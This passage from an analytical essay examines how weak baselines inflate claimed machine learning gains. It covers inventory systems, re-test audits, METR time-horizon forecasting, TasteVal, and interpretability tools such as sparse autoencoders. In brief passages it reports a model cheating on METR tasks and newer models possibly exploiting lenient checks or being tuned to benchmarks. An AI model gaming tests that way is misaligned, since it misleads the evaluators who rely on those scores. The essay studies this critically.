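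On Alibaba's records, the two changes together turned DDPG from the worst method into the best. Without them, the share of days that products were out of stock was 10.1 percentage points higher, and goods stayed in the warehouse 6.1 days longer. Each method had ten tuning trials, and a DDPG trial took about a day.

Alibaba then introduced the system on Tmall, its online shopping platform, in stages:

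- **July 2024:** In a trial on 10% of imported products, the share of days out of stock fell by 0.83% and the average time in stock by 9.5 days, relative to the other 90%.
- **April 2025:** Alibaba extended the system to all imported products and 87% of domestic ones. Time in stock was one day shorter for imported products and two days shorter for domestic ones than in a simulation of the old system, with no clear change in shortages.
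- **July and August 2025:** Time in stock for imported products was 20% lower than a year earlier.
- **October 2025:** The system covered all the products that Alibaba manages on Tmall, in over a million combinations of product and warehouse.

The April figures are the most useful. Alibaba chose problem products for the 2024 trial, and products that are doing unusually badly tend to improve anyway. The 20% drop could have many causes besides the new system. The April figures cover nearly all products, but they compare real results with simulated ones, so an error in the simulation could look like a gain. Alibaba estimates that the April improvement cut its stock by 350 million yuan, or 7%, and saves about 13 million yuan a year in the cost of capital.

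The old system mixed earlier learned policies with methods that forecast demand and then calculate an order. For domestic products, it used a quick and fairly crude calculation, which partly explains the larger gain there. The tests show that building a base-stock rule into a learned policy improves it, and that the result probably beat Alibaba's old system. None of them compared DeepStock with a carefully tuned base-stock rule, so they don't show how much better it is than the rule alone.

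### Companies testing their own systems

Much of the favourable evidence comes from companies that built the systems they tested, including Amazon, Alibaba and IBM. Harsha and colleagues, led by IBM researchers, report that their method beat existing ones by up to 14.7% on average in simulated supply chains. It learns the long-term value of stock, then uses an exact solver to choose each order. The baselines included base-stock rules, which are not optimal for those networks.

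A company has reason to present its system well, but it also loses money if the system orders badly, so adopting it across a whole business is some evidence that it works. Random assignment, as in Amazon's experiment, also makes it harder to choose products that favour the system. Outsiders have more difficulty checking the choice of baseline. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their paper and similar ones from Amazon and JD.com, another Chinese retailer, omit many details for confidentiality. Alvo and colleagues, at Columbia University, were also testing their own method, but they published their code and test problems, so anyone can try a better-tuned rule against it.

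## How often do claimed gains vanish, where anyone has counted?

The re-tests described so far can't show how often claimed gains vanish, because researchers chose which claims to re-test one at a time, often picking ones that looked doubtful. Estimating that rate for agents would require a random sample of papers, and as of December 2026 nobody appears to have drawn one and re-tested its claims against stronger baselines.

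Three recent projects address part of this question. *The novelty exposed* (2026) uses a random sample of 40 technical reports on open-weight language models, rather than agent papers. Two language models read each report and recorded whether its claims came with ablations, but nobody re-ran the experiments. Moghadasi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, scored how fully benchmark papers describe their own tests. Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38 out of 1, and four on older, static benchmarks averaged 0.66. None of the eight gave the cost of running the models, which makes a matched re-test hard to design. *RECLAIM* (2026) has AI agents repeat the experiments in machine learning papers. This tests whether the results can be reproduced, but not whether a better baseline would match them.

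The nearest counts come from other parts of machine learning.

### Solvers for fluid equations

McGreivy and Hakim tried to find every article available by April 2023 that used machine learning to solve equations related to fluid flow and compared its speed with a standard solver's. They found 82. In 76 of them the new method won, in 4 it lost, and in 2 the result was similar or mixed. They then checked the 76 winners against two rules:

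1. Compare the two methods at equal accuracy or equal running time.
2. Use a standard solver that is efficient for the equation in question.

The first rule matters because a standard solver can trade accuracy for speed. It divides space into a grid and time into steps. In two dimensions, making the grid and the time steps four times coarser can cut the work by a factor of 64. If a network is only as accurate as the coarse version, comparing it with the fine version can overstate its speedup by up to a factor of 64.

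Sixty of the 76 articles (79%) broke at least one rule, 2 more may have done so, and 14 followed both. Of the 60, 25 used an inefficient solver, and the other 35 broke only the rule about accuracy. McGreivy and Hakim passed an article whenever they were unsure, so harsh marking probably didn't inflate the 79%. If the 76 articles were a random sample from a larger literature of the same kind, the 95% interval would be 69% to 87%.

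Articles with weaker baselines tended to claim larger speed-ups. Among the 14 articles that followed both rules, the largest speed-up given as a main result was four to five times. Several of the other 60 claimed speed-ups of 1,000 times or more, and one claimed a million times.

McGreivy and Hakim also re-ran ten of the 60 comparisons, mostly from highly cited articles, with better solvers. The gain vanished in seven and shrank in three. In nine of the ten, the better solver was at least a hundred times faster than the article's baseline. One network that had appeared 12 times as fast as its baseline was 35 to 500 times slower than the better solver. With only ten cases, the 95% interval for the share of gains that vanish is wide, from 40% to 89%.

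Most failures also go unreported. McGreivy and Hakim randomly sampled 60 articles on physics-informed neural networks, a method that researchers know is slower than standard solvers on these problems. Only 8% of those articles mentioned relative speed in the abstract, and 12% mentioned it anywhere. Of the 76 articles that reported wins, 80% mentioned it in the abstract. The 76 wins out of 82 are therefore weak evidence of how often such methods succeed.

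### Recommender systems

A recommender system picks products, films or articles to show each user. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, searched the proceedings of four conferences from 2015 to 2018 and found 18 papers that proposed neural networks for this task. They could reproduce seven with reasonable effort, and re-ran those alongside simple baselines, trying 35 settings for each baseline.

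One baseline shows everyone the most popular items. Another recommends items similar to those the user has already chosen. If the records show only who chose what, the similarity of two items is

number of users who chose both ÷ (√(n₁n₂) + h)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of users who chose each item. The setting h prevents coincidences from counting too much. Suppose 100 people watched one film, 400 watched another, and 80 watched both. With h at 0, their similarity is 0.4, while two obscure films that the same single person watched have a similarity of 1. With h at 20, the figures are 0.36 and 0.05, which is much more sensible.

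One of the seven papers introduced a network called CMN and compared it with this baseline without using h. The table shows how often the system's top five recommendations included an item the researchers had hidden from it.

| Dataset | Most popular items | Best tuned personalised baseline | CMN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CiteULike-a | 18.0% | 82.3% | 80.7% |
| Pinterest | 16.7% | 70.2% | 68.7% |
| Epinions | 54.3% | 38.2% | 42.0% |

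CMN beat the personalised baselines on Epinions, but recommending the same popular items to everyone worked better still. Six of the seven networks failed to beat the simple methods consistently. The seventh beat them but did not consistently outperform a well-tuned linear model.

*A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), an extended study, covered 26 papers from six conferences. Only 12 of the papers had a reproducible set-up. Simple methods such as the similarity rule outperformed 8 of the 12 networks. Adding older machine learning methods to the baselines raised the number to 11, and the remaining network was clearly better on only one dataset. The 95% interval for 11 of 12 is 65% to 99%.

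That interval excludes the 14 papers that nobody could test. With them included, the share that vanished would be 42% (11 of 26) if all of their gains were real and 96% if none were. The standard was also strict, since a network had to consistently beat up to 13 baselines, and the best of 13 scores will be partly due to luck.

### Deep learning in leading journals

Ellington and colleagues took 36 natural science prediction tasks, such as predicting how well compounds dissolve and how strongly drugs bind to proteins, from papers published between January 2024 and September 2026 in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals. Claude Opus 5 made five separate attempts at a baseline for each task. The baselines covered a median of 95.5% and a mean of 85.7% of the distance from a trivial predictor's score to the published deep learning score. The typical baseline matched or beat the published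 score on 12 of the 36 tasks (33%, with a 95% interval of 20% to 50%).

The 95.5% and the 33% describe the same experiment, but the 33% is closer to the share of claimed gains that vanish. On a task about chemical changes to proteins, the trivial predictor scored 0.50 and the deep network 0.95. A baseline that covered 95.5% of the distance between them would score 0.93, and the remaining 0.02 could be the network's whole gain. The 33% may be too low. If a baseline and a network were equally good, the baseline would score lower by chance about half the time, so some of the other 24 gains could also be illusory.

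Several features of the experiment favoured the baselines:

- Of the 157 programs that produced a score, 47 used PyTorch, a library for building neural networks.
- For most tasks, the documentation that Claude could read included the published score.
- The team compared the baselines with published scores and didn't re-run the original networks. For 13 tasks, the published score covered several ways of splitting the data, while the baseline used one.

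Seeing the published score probably made little difference. On a separate set of nine tasks, Claude averaged 88% of the distance both when it couldn't see the score and when it could see it and had five times as long to run. Claude also doesn't seem to have relied on its memory of the papers. On the same nine tasks, the median fell from 88% with the full paper and data to 17% with only the abstract and the test inputs.

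Deep learning kept a large lead on six tasks, where the baselines got less than halfway to its score. All six tasks used raw sequences or molecular structures as input instead of a table of measurements. But the baselines did well on several other tasks with such inputs, and each of the six had at least one attempt that produced no score.

### Weak baselines and vanished gains

The 79% from the fluid equations and the 33% from the journals are not two estimates of the same thing. The first is the share of papers with a weak baseline, and the second is the share of gains that a stronger baseline eliminated. They are connected by

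vanishing rate = w × v + (1 − w) × u

where w is the share of claims with a weak baseline, v is the share of those that vanish, and u is the share of the other claims that vanish, for example because the original result was lucky.

For the fluid equations, w is 0.79 and v, estimated from the ten re-runs, is 0.70. If every gain over a strong baseline is real, the vanishing rate is 0.79 × 0.70, or 55%. The low ends of both intervals give 27%, and the high ends give 77%. This range still assumes that the ten re-run articles, most of them famous, are typical of the 60.

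The share of papers with weak baselines also depends on how strictly researchers define "weak". *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) collects published scores for methods that learn from graphs. In 67.1% of the papers, at least one score was significantly worse than one that another paper had already recorded for the same method. A paper with many baselines can easily meet this definition. If each baseline score had a 10% chance of being too low, 65% of papers with ten baseline scores would have at least one low score. On any one dataset, at most 29.6% of individual results fell short. Papers using a benchmark with a maintained public leaderboard did better, perhaps because researchers could look up the best scores.

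A low baseline can also leave it unclear whether a claimed gain is real. Chandak and colleagues found low baselines in their audit of reinforcement learning papers but didn't re-test the trained models because they knew of no released copies, as they explained in the comments on the audit's LessWrong version. A reader concluded that the papers gave too little evidence for their claims, which is a weaker charge than saying the gains were false.

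Other claimed gains are too small to judge. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) gathers 60 reported improvements on benchmarks in which a language model grades the answers. The median improvement was 0.28 points on a scale from 0 to 5, less than every noise level the study measured. But the study measured noise with 30 questions per test, and published tests usually have more questions and therefore less noise.

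### The counts side by side

The next table compares the three reviews with the agent re-tests from earlier sections. "Vanished" means the stronger baseline matched or beat the new method.

| Field | Re-test | Tested | Vanished | How the researchers chose the claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid equations | McGreivy and Hakim | 10 articles | 7 | Mostly highly cited, all with weak baselines |
| Recommender systems | Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues | 12 papers | 11 | Every reproducible paper from six conferences |
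| Science journals | Ellington and colleagues | 36 tasks | 12 | Leading journals, public data |
| Simulated walking | Mania and colleagues | 6 tasks | 4 | Standard benchmark tasks |
| PPO's lead over TRPO | Engstrom and colleagues | 3 tasks | 1 | One famous algorithm |
| Mathematics training | Hochlehnert and colleagues | 7 models | 4 | Published models with the same starting point |
| Mixed-policy training | Limozin and colleagues | 5 methods | 5 | Methods said to beat the standard recipe |
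| Automatic multi-agent designs | Jwalapuram and colleagues | 24 pairings | 19 | Six frameworks on four benchmarks, GPT-5 only |
| Multi-agent designs | Sajjadi Mohammadabadi | 123 comparisons | 53 | Nine studies, six of them sceptical |
| Program search | Gideoni and colleagues | 9 problems | 6 | Problems from the AlphaEvolve paper |
| Engineering simulation | Shi and Zhang | 6 benchmarks | 6 | Benchmarks with specialised agents |
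| Routing | Liu and colleagues | 4 problem sets | 3 | One hybrid solver |
| Perishable stock | Maggiar and colleagues | 3 shelf lives | 3 | Cases with a gain over the textbook rule |
| Amazon's stock | Madeka and colleagues | 2 starting stocks | 0 | The company's own method |

Adding up the rows would be a mistake because some count papers and others count tasks within a single paper. The 123 multi-agent comparisons would outnumber all the recommender papers ten to one. A single study's result can also depend on the measure used. For simulated walking, the table counts the tasks on which random search needed fewer practice attempts than its rivals to reach a target reward. Comparing the highest rewards instead gives five of eight tasks.

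The definition of a gain matters even more for the automatic multi-agent designs. In 16 of the 24 pairings, the framework scored no higher than a single call to GPT-5, so there was no gain to erase. The five-sample vote erased three of the gains in the other eight, or 38%. That is close to the 43% in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's larger collection, which counts only systems that had beaten a single call. Across all 24 pairings, though, a user would have done at least as well with the vote in 19.

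### Which claims get re-tested

Famous papers are more likely to be re-tested. The seven that Chandak and colleagues examined had each received between about 100 and 3,000 likes on the social network X, and tens or hundreds of thousands of views. A paper often becomes popular because its result is large or surprising, and in the fluid-equation review such results tended to have the weakest baselines. Re-tests of famous papers therefore probably overstate how often ordinary gains vanish. But selection for fame can't explain everything, because Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues went through whole conference proceedings and found the highest rate of vanished gains among the three reviews.

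Auditors may also publish selectively, because an audit that overturns a well-known result makes a more interesting paper than one that confirms it. Suppose researchers re-test 100 gains and 30 vanish. If they publish 80% of the audits that overturn a gain and 20% of those that confirm one, readers will see 24 vanished gains and 14 confirmed ones, a failure rate of 63% instead of the true 30%. Nobody knows the real publication rates, so this bias is hard to correct.

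A re-test can also be unfair to the new method. Researchers running one want a strong baseline and may put little effort into the new method, as Google's researchers alleged when Cheng and colleagues tested the chip-layout method without pre-training. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues tuned their baselines and mostly kept the networks' published settings, which seems fair because the networks' developers had reported those settings as the best for the same data. The risk is greater when a method is tested on new tasks with its default settings, as Jwalapuram and colleagues did with the multi-agent frameworks.

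Claims in one field often depend on the same baseline, so they can fail together. *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* (Korkmaz, 2026) describes a case from Atari games. Researchers compared methods that learn from only 100,000 interactions with a type of algorithm that had done best with 200 million frames of play, assuming it would also be the strongest with little data. Korkmaz's experiments contradict this, and a proof for a simplified setting shows that the ranking can reverse, because a network with less capacity can learn faster at first. SimPLe and at least five other methods relied on the same assumption. Six papers that share a baseline provide less evidence about a field than six independent ones, so the 95% intervals above, which treat papers as independent, are too narrow.

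Other biases make the rates too low. Researchers can re-test only papers with usable code or data, and a team that is confident in its result may be more willing to share them. An auditor may also stop before finding the best baseline. When Ellington and colleagues gave Claude five hours per task instead of one 30-minute attempt, the average share of the distance covered rose from 88% to 96%, though with only nine tasks the rise could be due to chance.

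## What do weak baselines do to forecasts of agent capability?

Forecasters often predict agent capability by extrapolating from past test results. If weak baselines or faulty tests inflated those results, the forecasts will be wrong too. Inflating every result by the same proportion usually moves a predicted date by a few months, while exaggerating the rate of improvement can move it by more than a year.

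### From test results to dates

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure for this purpose. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the calculation has four steps:

1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times.
2. The agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time people needed.
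4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/H)ˢ)

where t is the task's length, H is the 50% horizon and s sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR measured a 50% horizon of 162 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes, which makes s about 0.82.

We can use this curve to convert a gain in points into months of progress. Suppose a scaffold raises success on 162-minute tasks from 50% to 60% and shifts the rest of the curve to match. The horizon grows by a factor of 1.5^(1/0.82), or 1.64. If horizons double every four months, that equals nearly three months of progress, while a 2-point gain equals about two weeks.

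METR's original analysis in March 2025 found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every four months more recently. The four-month figure is now the usual one. For example, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives it in a summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article.

### Errors of level and errors of slope

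If ability doubles every D months, growing by a factor of R takes D × log₂(R) months. A tenfold rise takes about 13 months when D is 4 and 20 months when D is 6.

A level error overstates ability by the same factor k at every date, so the true horizon reaches any given target D × log₂(k) months later than forecast, where D is the doubling time in months. A slope error gets the doubling time wrong, so the forecast error grows with the distance to the target. The table shows how much later each milestone would arrive than a forecast with a four-month doubling time predicts.

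| Error in the forecast | 4-fold rise | 10-fold rise | 100-fold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon overstated by a factor of 1.5 | 2.3 months | 2.3 months | 2.3 months |
| Horizon overstated by a factor of 2.3 | 4.8 months | 4.8 months | 4.8 months |
| Doubling time is really 4.4 months | 0.8 months | 1.3 months | 2.7 months |
| Doubling time is really 6 months | 4.0 months | 6.6 months | 13.3 months |
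| Doubling time is really 7 months | 6.0 months | 10.0 months | 19.9 months |

METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows several sources of error in the estimated level of a model's time horizon. When METR left out seven faulty tasks, the horizon rose by 28%, equivalent to 1.4 months of progress on the trend. The earlier GPT-5's horizon rose by the same proportion, so the comparison between the two models didn't change. Counting runs in which the model cheated as successes would have raised the horizon from 162 to 230 minutes, equivalent to two months of progress. The 95% interval ran from 75 to 350 minutes, or about four and a half months in either direction. Much of that uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks and affects all models alike, so METR knows the trend better than it knows any one model's horizon.

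An error of level becomes an error of slope if it grows over time. Suppose measured horizons double every D months over a period of M months, but the newest models' horizons are inflated k times as much as the oldest models'. The true doubling time is

M/(M/D − log₂(k))

With D at 4 and k at 1.5, the true doubling time is 4.3 months if the data cover three years and 5.0 months if they cover only one. Because the error is larger over shorter periods, estimates of recent acceleration are the most vulnerable to it. The error could arise if developers tune newer models to popular benchmarks, or if newer models are better at exploiting lenient checks.

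Errors in the assumed growth rate have recently made forecasts too cautious. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast for the end of 2026 that started from Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied under 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra raised the median guess to 24 in case the trend was speeding up. Cotra's 80th percentile was 40 hours, which would require horizons to double every four months. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours.

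The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, made a similar correction. It shortened its estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Partly for this reason, Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The forecast is for when a leading company would rather lay off its software engineers than give up AI for coding.

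### Human times as a baseline

The baseline for time horizons is the people whose working times define each task's length. They are skilled professionals with about five years of experience on average, but they know less about each task than someone who already works on the project. METR therefore thinks its figures probably overstate how long an expert would need. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours in its updated set and estimated the others.

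*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons with this uncertainty included. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, because a task is harder than it looks if only the fastest people finish it. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If the doubling time is four months, that shifts the date of a tenfold rise by at most about six weeks.

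The slope could still be biased. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest. Newer models' horizons depend mostly on long tasks, so METR would be understating recent progress. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

METR says the trend is also somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks. By May 2026 the tasks were nearly too easy for the best models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe AI research abilities as both rapidly improving and "getting harder to measure" in the title of their November update.

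### Tests that understate ability

A poor scaffold or a small budget makes an agent look weaker than it is, so forecasts based on that result put future capabilities at too late a date. METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at under an hour in OpenAI's Codex scaffold and 162 minutes in METR's own. The task sets differed slightly, but a tester who had used only Codex might have placed the model about six months behind its actual capability.

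Uneven testing effort across models can also distort the trend. If testers learn to get more out of newer models but never retest the old ones, the trend looks too steep. If they keep a scaffold that suits only the old models, the trend looks too flat, as when Opus 4.5 scored below its predecessor on CORE-Bench in the benchmark's standard scaffold.

METR tries to avoid this by choosing and adjusting a scaffold for each model on a small set of practice tasks, then running the real test on other tasks. But it allows only one attempt at a time, while a user with a reliable checker could retry. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying could turn the mixed third into successes, raising the success rate from about half to two thirds. By the formula above, that would equal about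 five months of progress.

### Credit for scaffolds and algorithms

Some forecasts add expected gains from better scaffolds and algorithms to the trend in models. Suppose a forecaster expects newer models to lengthen horizons eightfold in a year and better scaffolds to double them again. Horizons would then grow 16-fold a year, doubling every three months, and a hundredfold rise would take 20 months. If the gain from scaffolds vanishes, the same rise would take 27 months.

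The re-tests of scaffolds and multi-agent designs don't support adding a separate, general multiplier to forecasts for planners, debates or teams of agents, because repeated sampling or a plain loop often did as well as those designs. Adding one to METR's trend would also count some gains twice, since METR has always tested models inside a scaffold and its results already include any general improvement in scaffolds.

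Forecasters should apply a similar discount to published gains from new training methods, and errors in those gains compound. Ten independent methods that each improve efficiency by 10% would together multiply it by 2.6. If half of each gain disappeared against better baselines, the ten would multiply it by 1.6, and if nine tenths disappeared, by only 1.1.

An influential 2023 estimate shows how weak baselines could distort a forecast. Davidson, Denain and colleagues estimated how much extra training compute would improve a model as much as prompting, tools, scaffolds and similar additions did. Most of the additions they surveyed helped more than a fivefold increase in compute would, and some helped more than a twentyfold increase would. They took the gains from published papers without re-running the experiments, so any errors from weak baselines in those papers carried over into their estimates.

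Later work suggests that small re-tests can also miss real progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) examined an estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Its small-scale tests of individual innovations accounted for a factor of less than ten. Much of the remainder seemed to come from the switch to transformers, the design behind today's language models. Their advantage over older networks grows with the amount of compute, so a small test would have made the improvement look minor.

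The only pattern that holds up in the re-tests is that the same plain agent does better with a newer model. In the security tests by Dhakal and colleagues, plain Codex gained 25 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, while neither of two specialised security prompts improved on the default one. Weak baselines should therefore have little effect on a forecast that follows one plain scaffold across successive models, although faults in the benchmark can still affect it.

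### Experts as the baseline in TasteVal

Forecasts of AI progress increasingly depend on how well AI can do AI research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures one part of this, the ability to choose experiments and draw conclusions from them. The tested model describes an experiment, and a fixed coding agent runs it and reports the result. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one powerful graphics card.

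The baseline comes from 24 experts, recruited from organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who worked under the same limits with the same coding agent. On each of the eight tasks, the best expert attempt became the baseline. A model's compute multiplier is

baseline's compute to reach a score ÷ model's compute to reach the same score

Opus 5.5, the best model, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37.

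This is a fairly strong baseline. It takes the best of about three expert attempts per task, while the model's figure averages up to six runs. An Opus 5.5 run also cost about $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert attempt, so a comparison at equal cost would probably favour the model more. But 40 hours of computing is a short project, and other experts might have done better. If a stronger baseline needed half as much compute, the multiplier would fall to about 1.15. At the doubling time that Jaffe and Sherburn measured, models would make up the difference in three months.

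That doubling time is the larger source of uncertainty. The compute multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of the models' final results has doubled only every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no clear acceleration. Both measures come from the same runs, but they can differ this much because progress within a run slows down. Suppose an expert reaches 95% of the final score after 20 hours and needs another 20 for the rest. A model that scores about 5% higher at every point would match the expert's final score in half the time, giving it a multiplier of 2. A forecaster interested in research speed would use the compute multiplier, but progress is much slower when measured by how good the results can get.

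Jaffe and Sherburn also tested how much the models relied on a clear measure of success by withholding the scoring program and validation data on four tasks. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, but both multipliers fell by slightly more than half, so the scoring program and data seem to inflate estimates of the models' capability more than estimates of how fast it is growing. The lower figures are pessimistic because the experts had the scoring program.

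Two other results bear on the value of elaborate designs. Opus 4.8 had almost the same multiplier doing the whole job alone (0.80) as it did working through the coding agent (0.84), and working alone cost about half as much. Making Opus 5.0 think longer between experiments raised its multiplier by a factor of 1.38, worth about 1.4 months of progress, but the interval for that factor runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may be no gain.

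The models' research habits may produce gains that vanish. In the transcripts Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the people behind the strongest human runs first measured how much results varied between runs, and later ignored single-run improvements smaller than that variation. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature, and neither did any of the human ones.

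Jaffe and Sherburn put their result into the AI Futures Project's model to see how it would change forecasts. They replaced Kokotajlo's estimate that research taste doubles every 8 points on a general index of AI ability with their own figure of 4.6 points. The probability that improving taste alone would make AI progress accelerate on its own rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call these naive extrapolations. The 95% interval for their figure runs from 3.1 to 8.8 points, so the data don't rule out Kokotajlo's estimate.

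Models do worse when they are scored on agreement with people. Anthropic asked models which of two safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Models chose correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 77% for other researchers. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared models' proposals with papers that researchers went on to publish in 2026, and the models fell well short of human research communities. Such tests can't show that a model has better judgement than the people it is compared with, because its correct disagreements would count as errors. TasteVal avoids this by scoring results, but it only covers problems that people have already chosen.

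### Forecasts based on Anthropic's pace

The AI Futures Project no longer relies mainly on time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that nobody knows what horizon would amount to fully automated coding, or whether any finite horizon would. They preferred to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They subtracted 1 before fitting the trend, because AI that doesn't help at all has an uplift of 1.

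Uplift from AI has a natural baseline, the same people working without it, but much of the data comes from people's own estimates. One reason for caution is that experienced open-source developers gained little or nothing from AI tools in METR's early-2025 experiment, even though agents already had time horizons of about an hour.

In November 2026, the group moved its forecasts forward sharply after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as the baseline, which was the company's own pace between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a central estimate of 1.9 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the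 data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

The figure was 1.4 when models from all developers were included. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, just as a weak baseline does. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Outsiders can't easily judge between these explanations, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

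METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. A simple calculation gives the same result (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), but would give 1.3 if the total speedup were 1.4 instead of 1.9. When they kept only the runs of their model that matched a factor of 1.7, the median date for AI that could replace the best human researchers was February 2027. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The forecasters all now expect this milestone in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown.

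The range of METR's estimates matters a great deal for that conclusion. A factor of 1.7 surprised the group because even its most aggressive forecast had put the chance of that by November below 4%. A factor of 1.3 would have been much weaker evidence of a change. But the forecast doesn't depend on claims that one agent design beats another, so the re-tests of scaffolds and training methods do little to undermine it.

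The group has erred in both directions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and later revised that figure to about 75%. At those rates, a predicted 24 months of progress would take 32 to 37. By November, they estimated that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

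### Doubts about what comes next

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) accepts that AI research will probably be automated sooner than expected, but is less sure that progress will then keep accelerating. A doubling of speed shows that a shortage of computing power for experiments does not yet prevent large gains, though it could become a serious limit later. If the most valuable new algorithms work only at larger scales, as transformers did, progress would also slow once training compute stopped growing.

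Forecasts may also be less reliable for work whose success is hard to check. In its November tests, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, lead author on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard study, welcomed the move towards more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. One round of such tests can't show how fast models are improving. If they also improve more slowly at open-ended work than at coding, forecasts based on checkable tasks will overestimate the rate of progress on much of what researchers do, even with strong baselines.

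## What do weak baselines do to the credibility of safety claims?

Developers use test results to argue that their models are safe, and the right baseline depends on the argument. A claim that a safety method works is a claim of improvement, so the method should beat the simplest alternative that does the same job. A claim that a model can't do something dangerous rests on comparing its test score with a dangerous level of skill, and is only as reliable as the testers' efforts to raise that score. A claim that a model adds little risk requires comparing people who have the model with people who have only existing tools.

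### Steering a model from the inside

As a language model processes text, each layer of its network produces activations, which are long lists of numbers that represent the text so far. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few "features" chosen from many thousands. Its training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

where x is the original list, x̂ is the reconstruction and λ sets the penalty for using more features. Researchers hoped that each feature would stand for one concept, so that they could detect the concept by reading the feature and steer the model by turning it up or down. A linear probe is a simpler detector. It is a weighted sum of the numbers in x, with weights learned from labelled examples of one concept.

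*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these tools with several alternatives on two of Google's Gemma models, using 500 concepts for each of four layers. The detection score is the chance that a passage containing the concept ranks above one without it. In the steering test, the model had to follow ordinary instructions while working the concept into its answers. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for use of the concept, relevance and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these three ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

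| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (the team's own method) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |
| Autoencoder, published labels | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

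Prompting beat the autoencoder at both tasks, while the linear probe beat the autoencoder only at detection. Counting words, which ignores the model's activations, did almost as well as the best version of the autoencoder. This is partly because the test was easy, since a language model wrote the passages and the words it used revealed the concepts.

The autoencoder with published labels also had less information than its rivals. The rivals learned from 144 examples of each concept, while the autoencoder relied on automatically written descriptions of its features. When Wu and colleagues used the same examples to choose the best feature, the autoencoder's detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, closing 90% of the gap to the best method. Poor labels therefore caused most of the deficit in detection, but they don't explain the deficit in steering, where choosing the feature this way didn't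 help.

The examples cost less than a cent per concept, so a safety team that knows what it is looking for has little reason to start with an autoencoder. But an autoencoder doesn't need a list of concepts in advance, and might reveal something nobody thought to look for. AxBench can't measure this advantage because it supplies every concept.

### A reply with better labels

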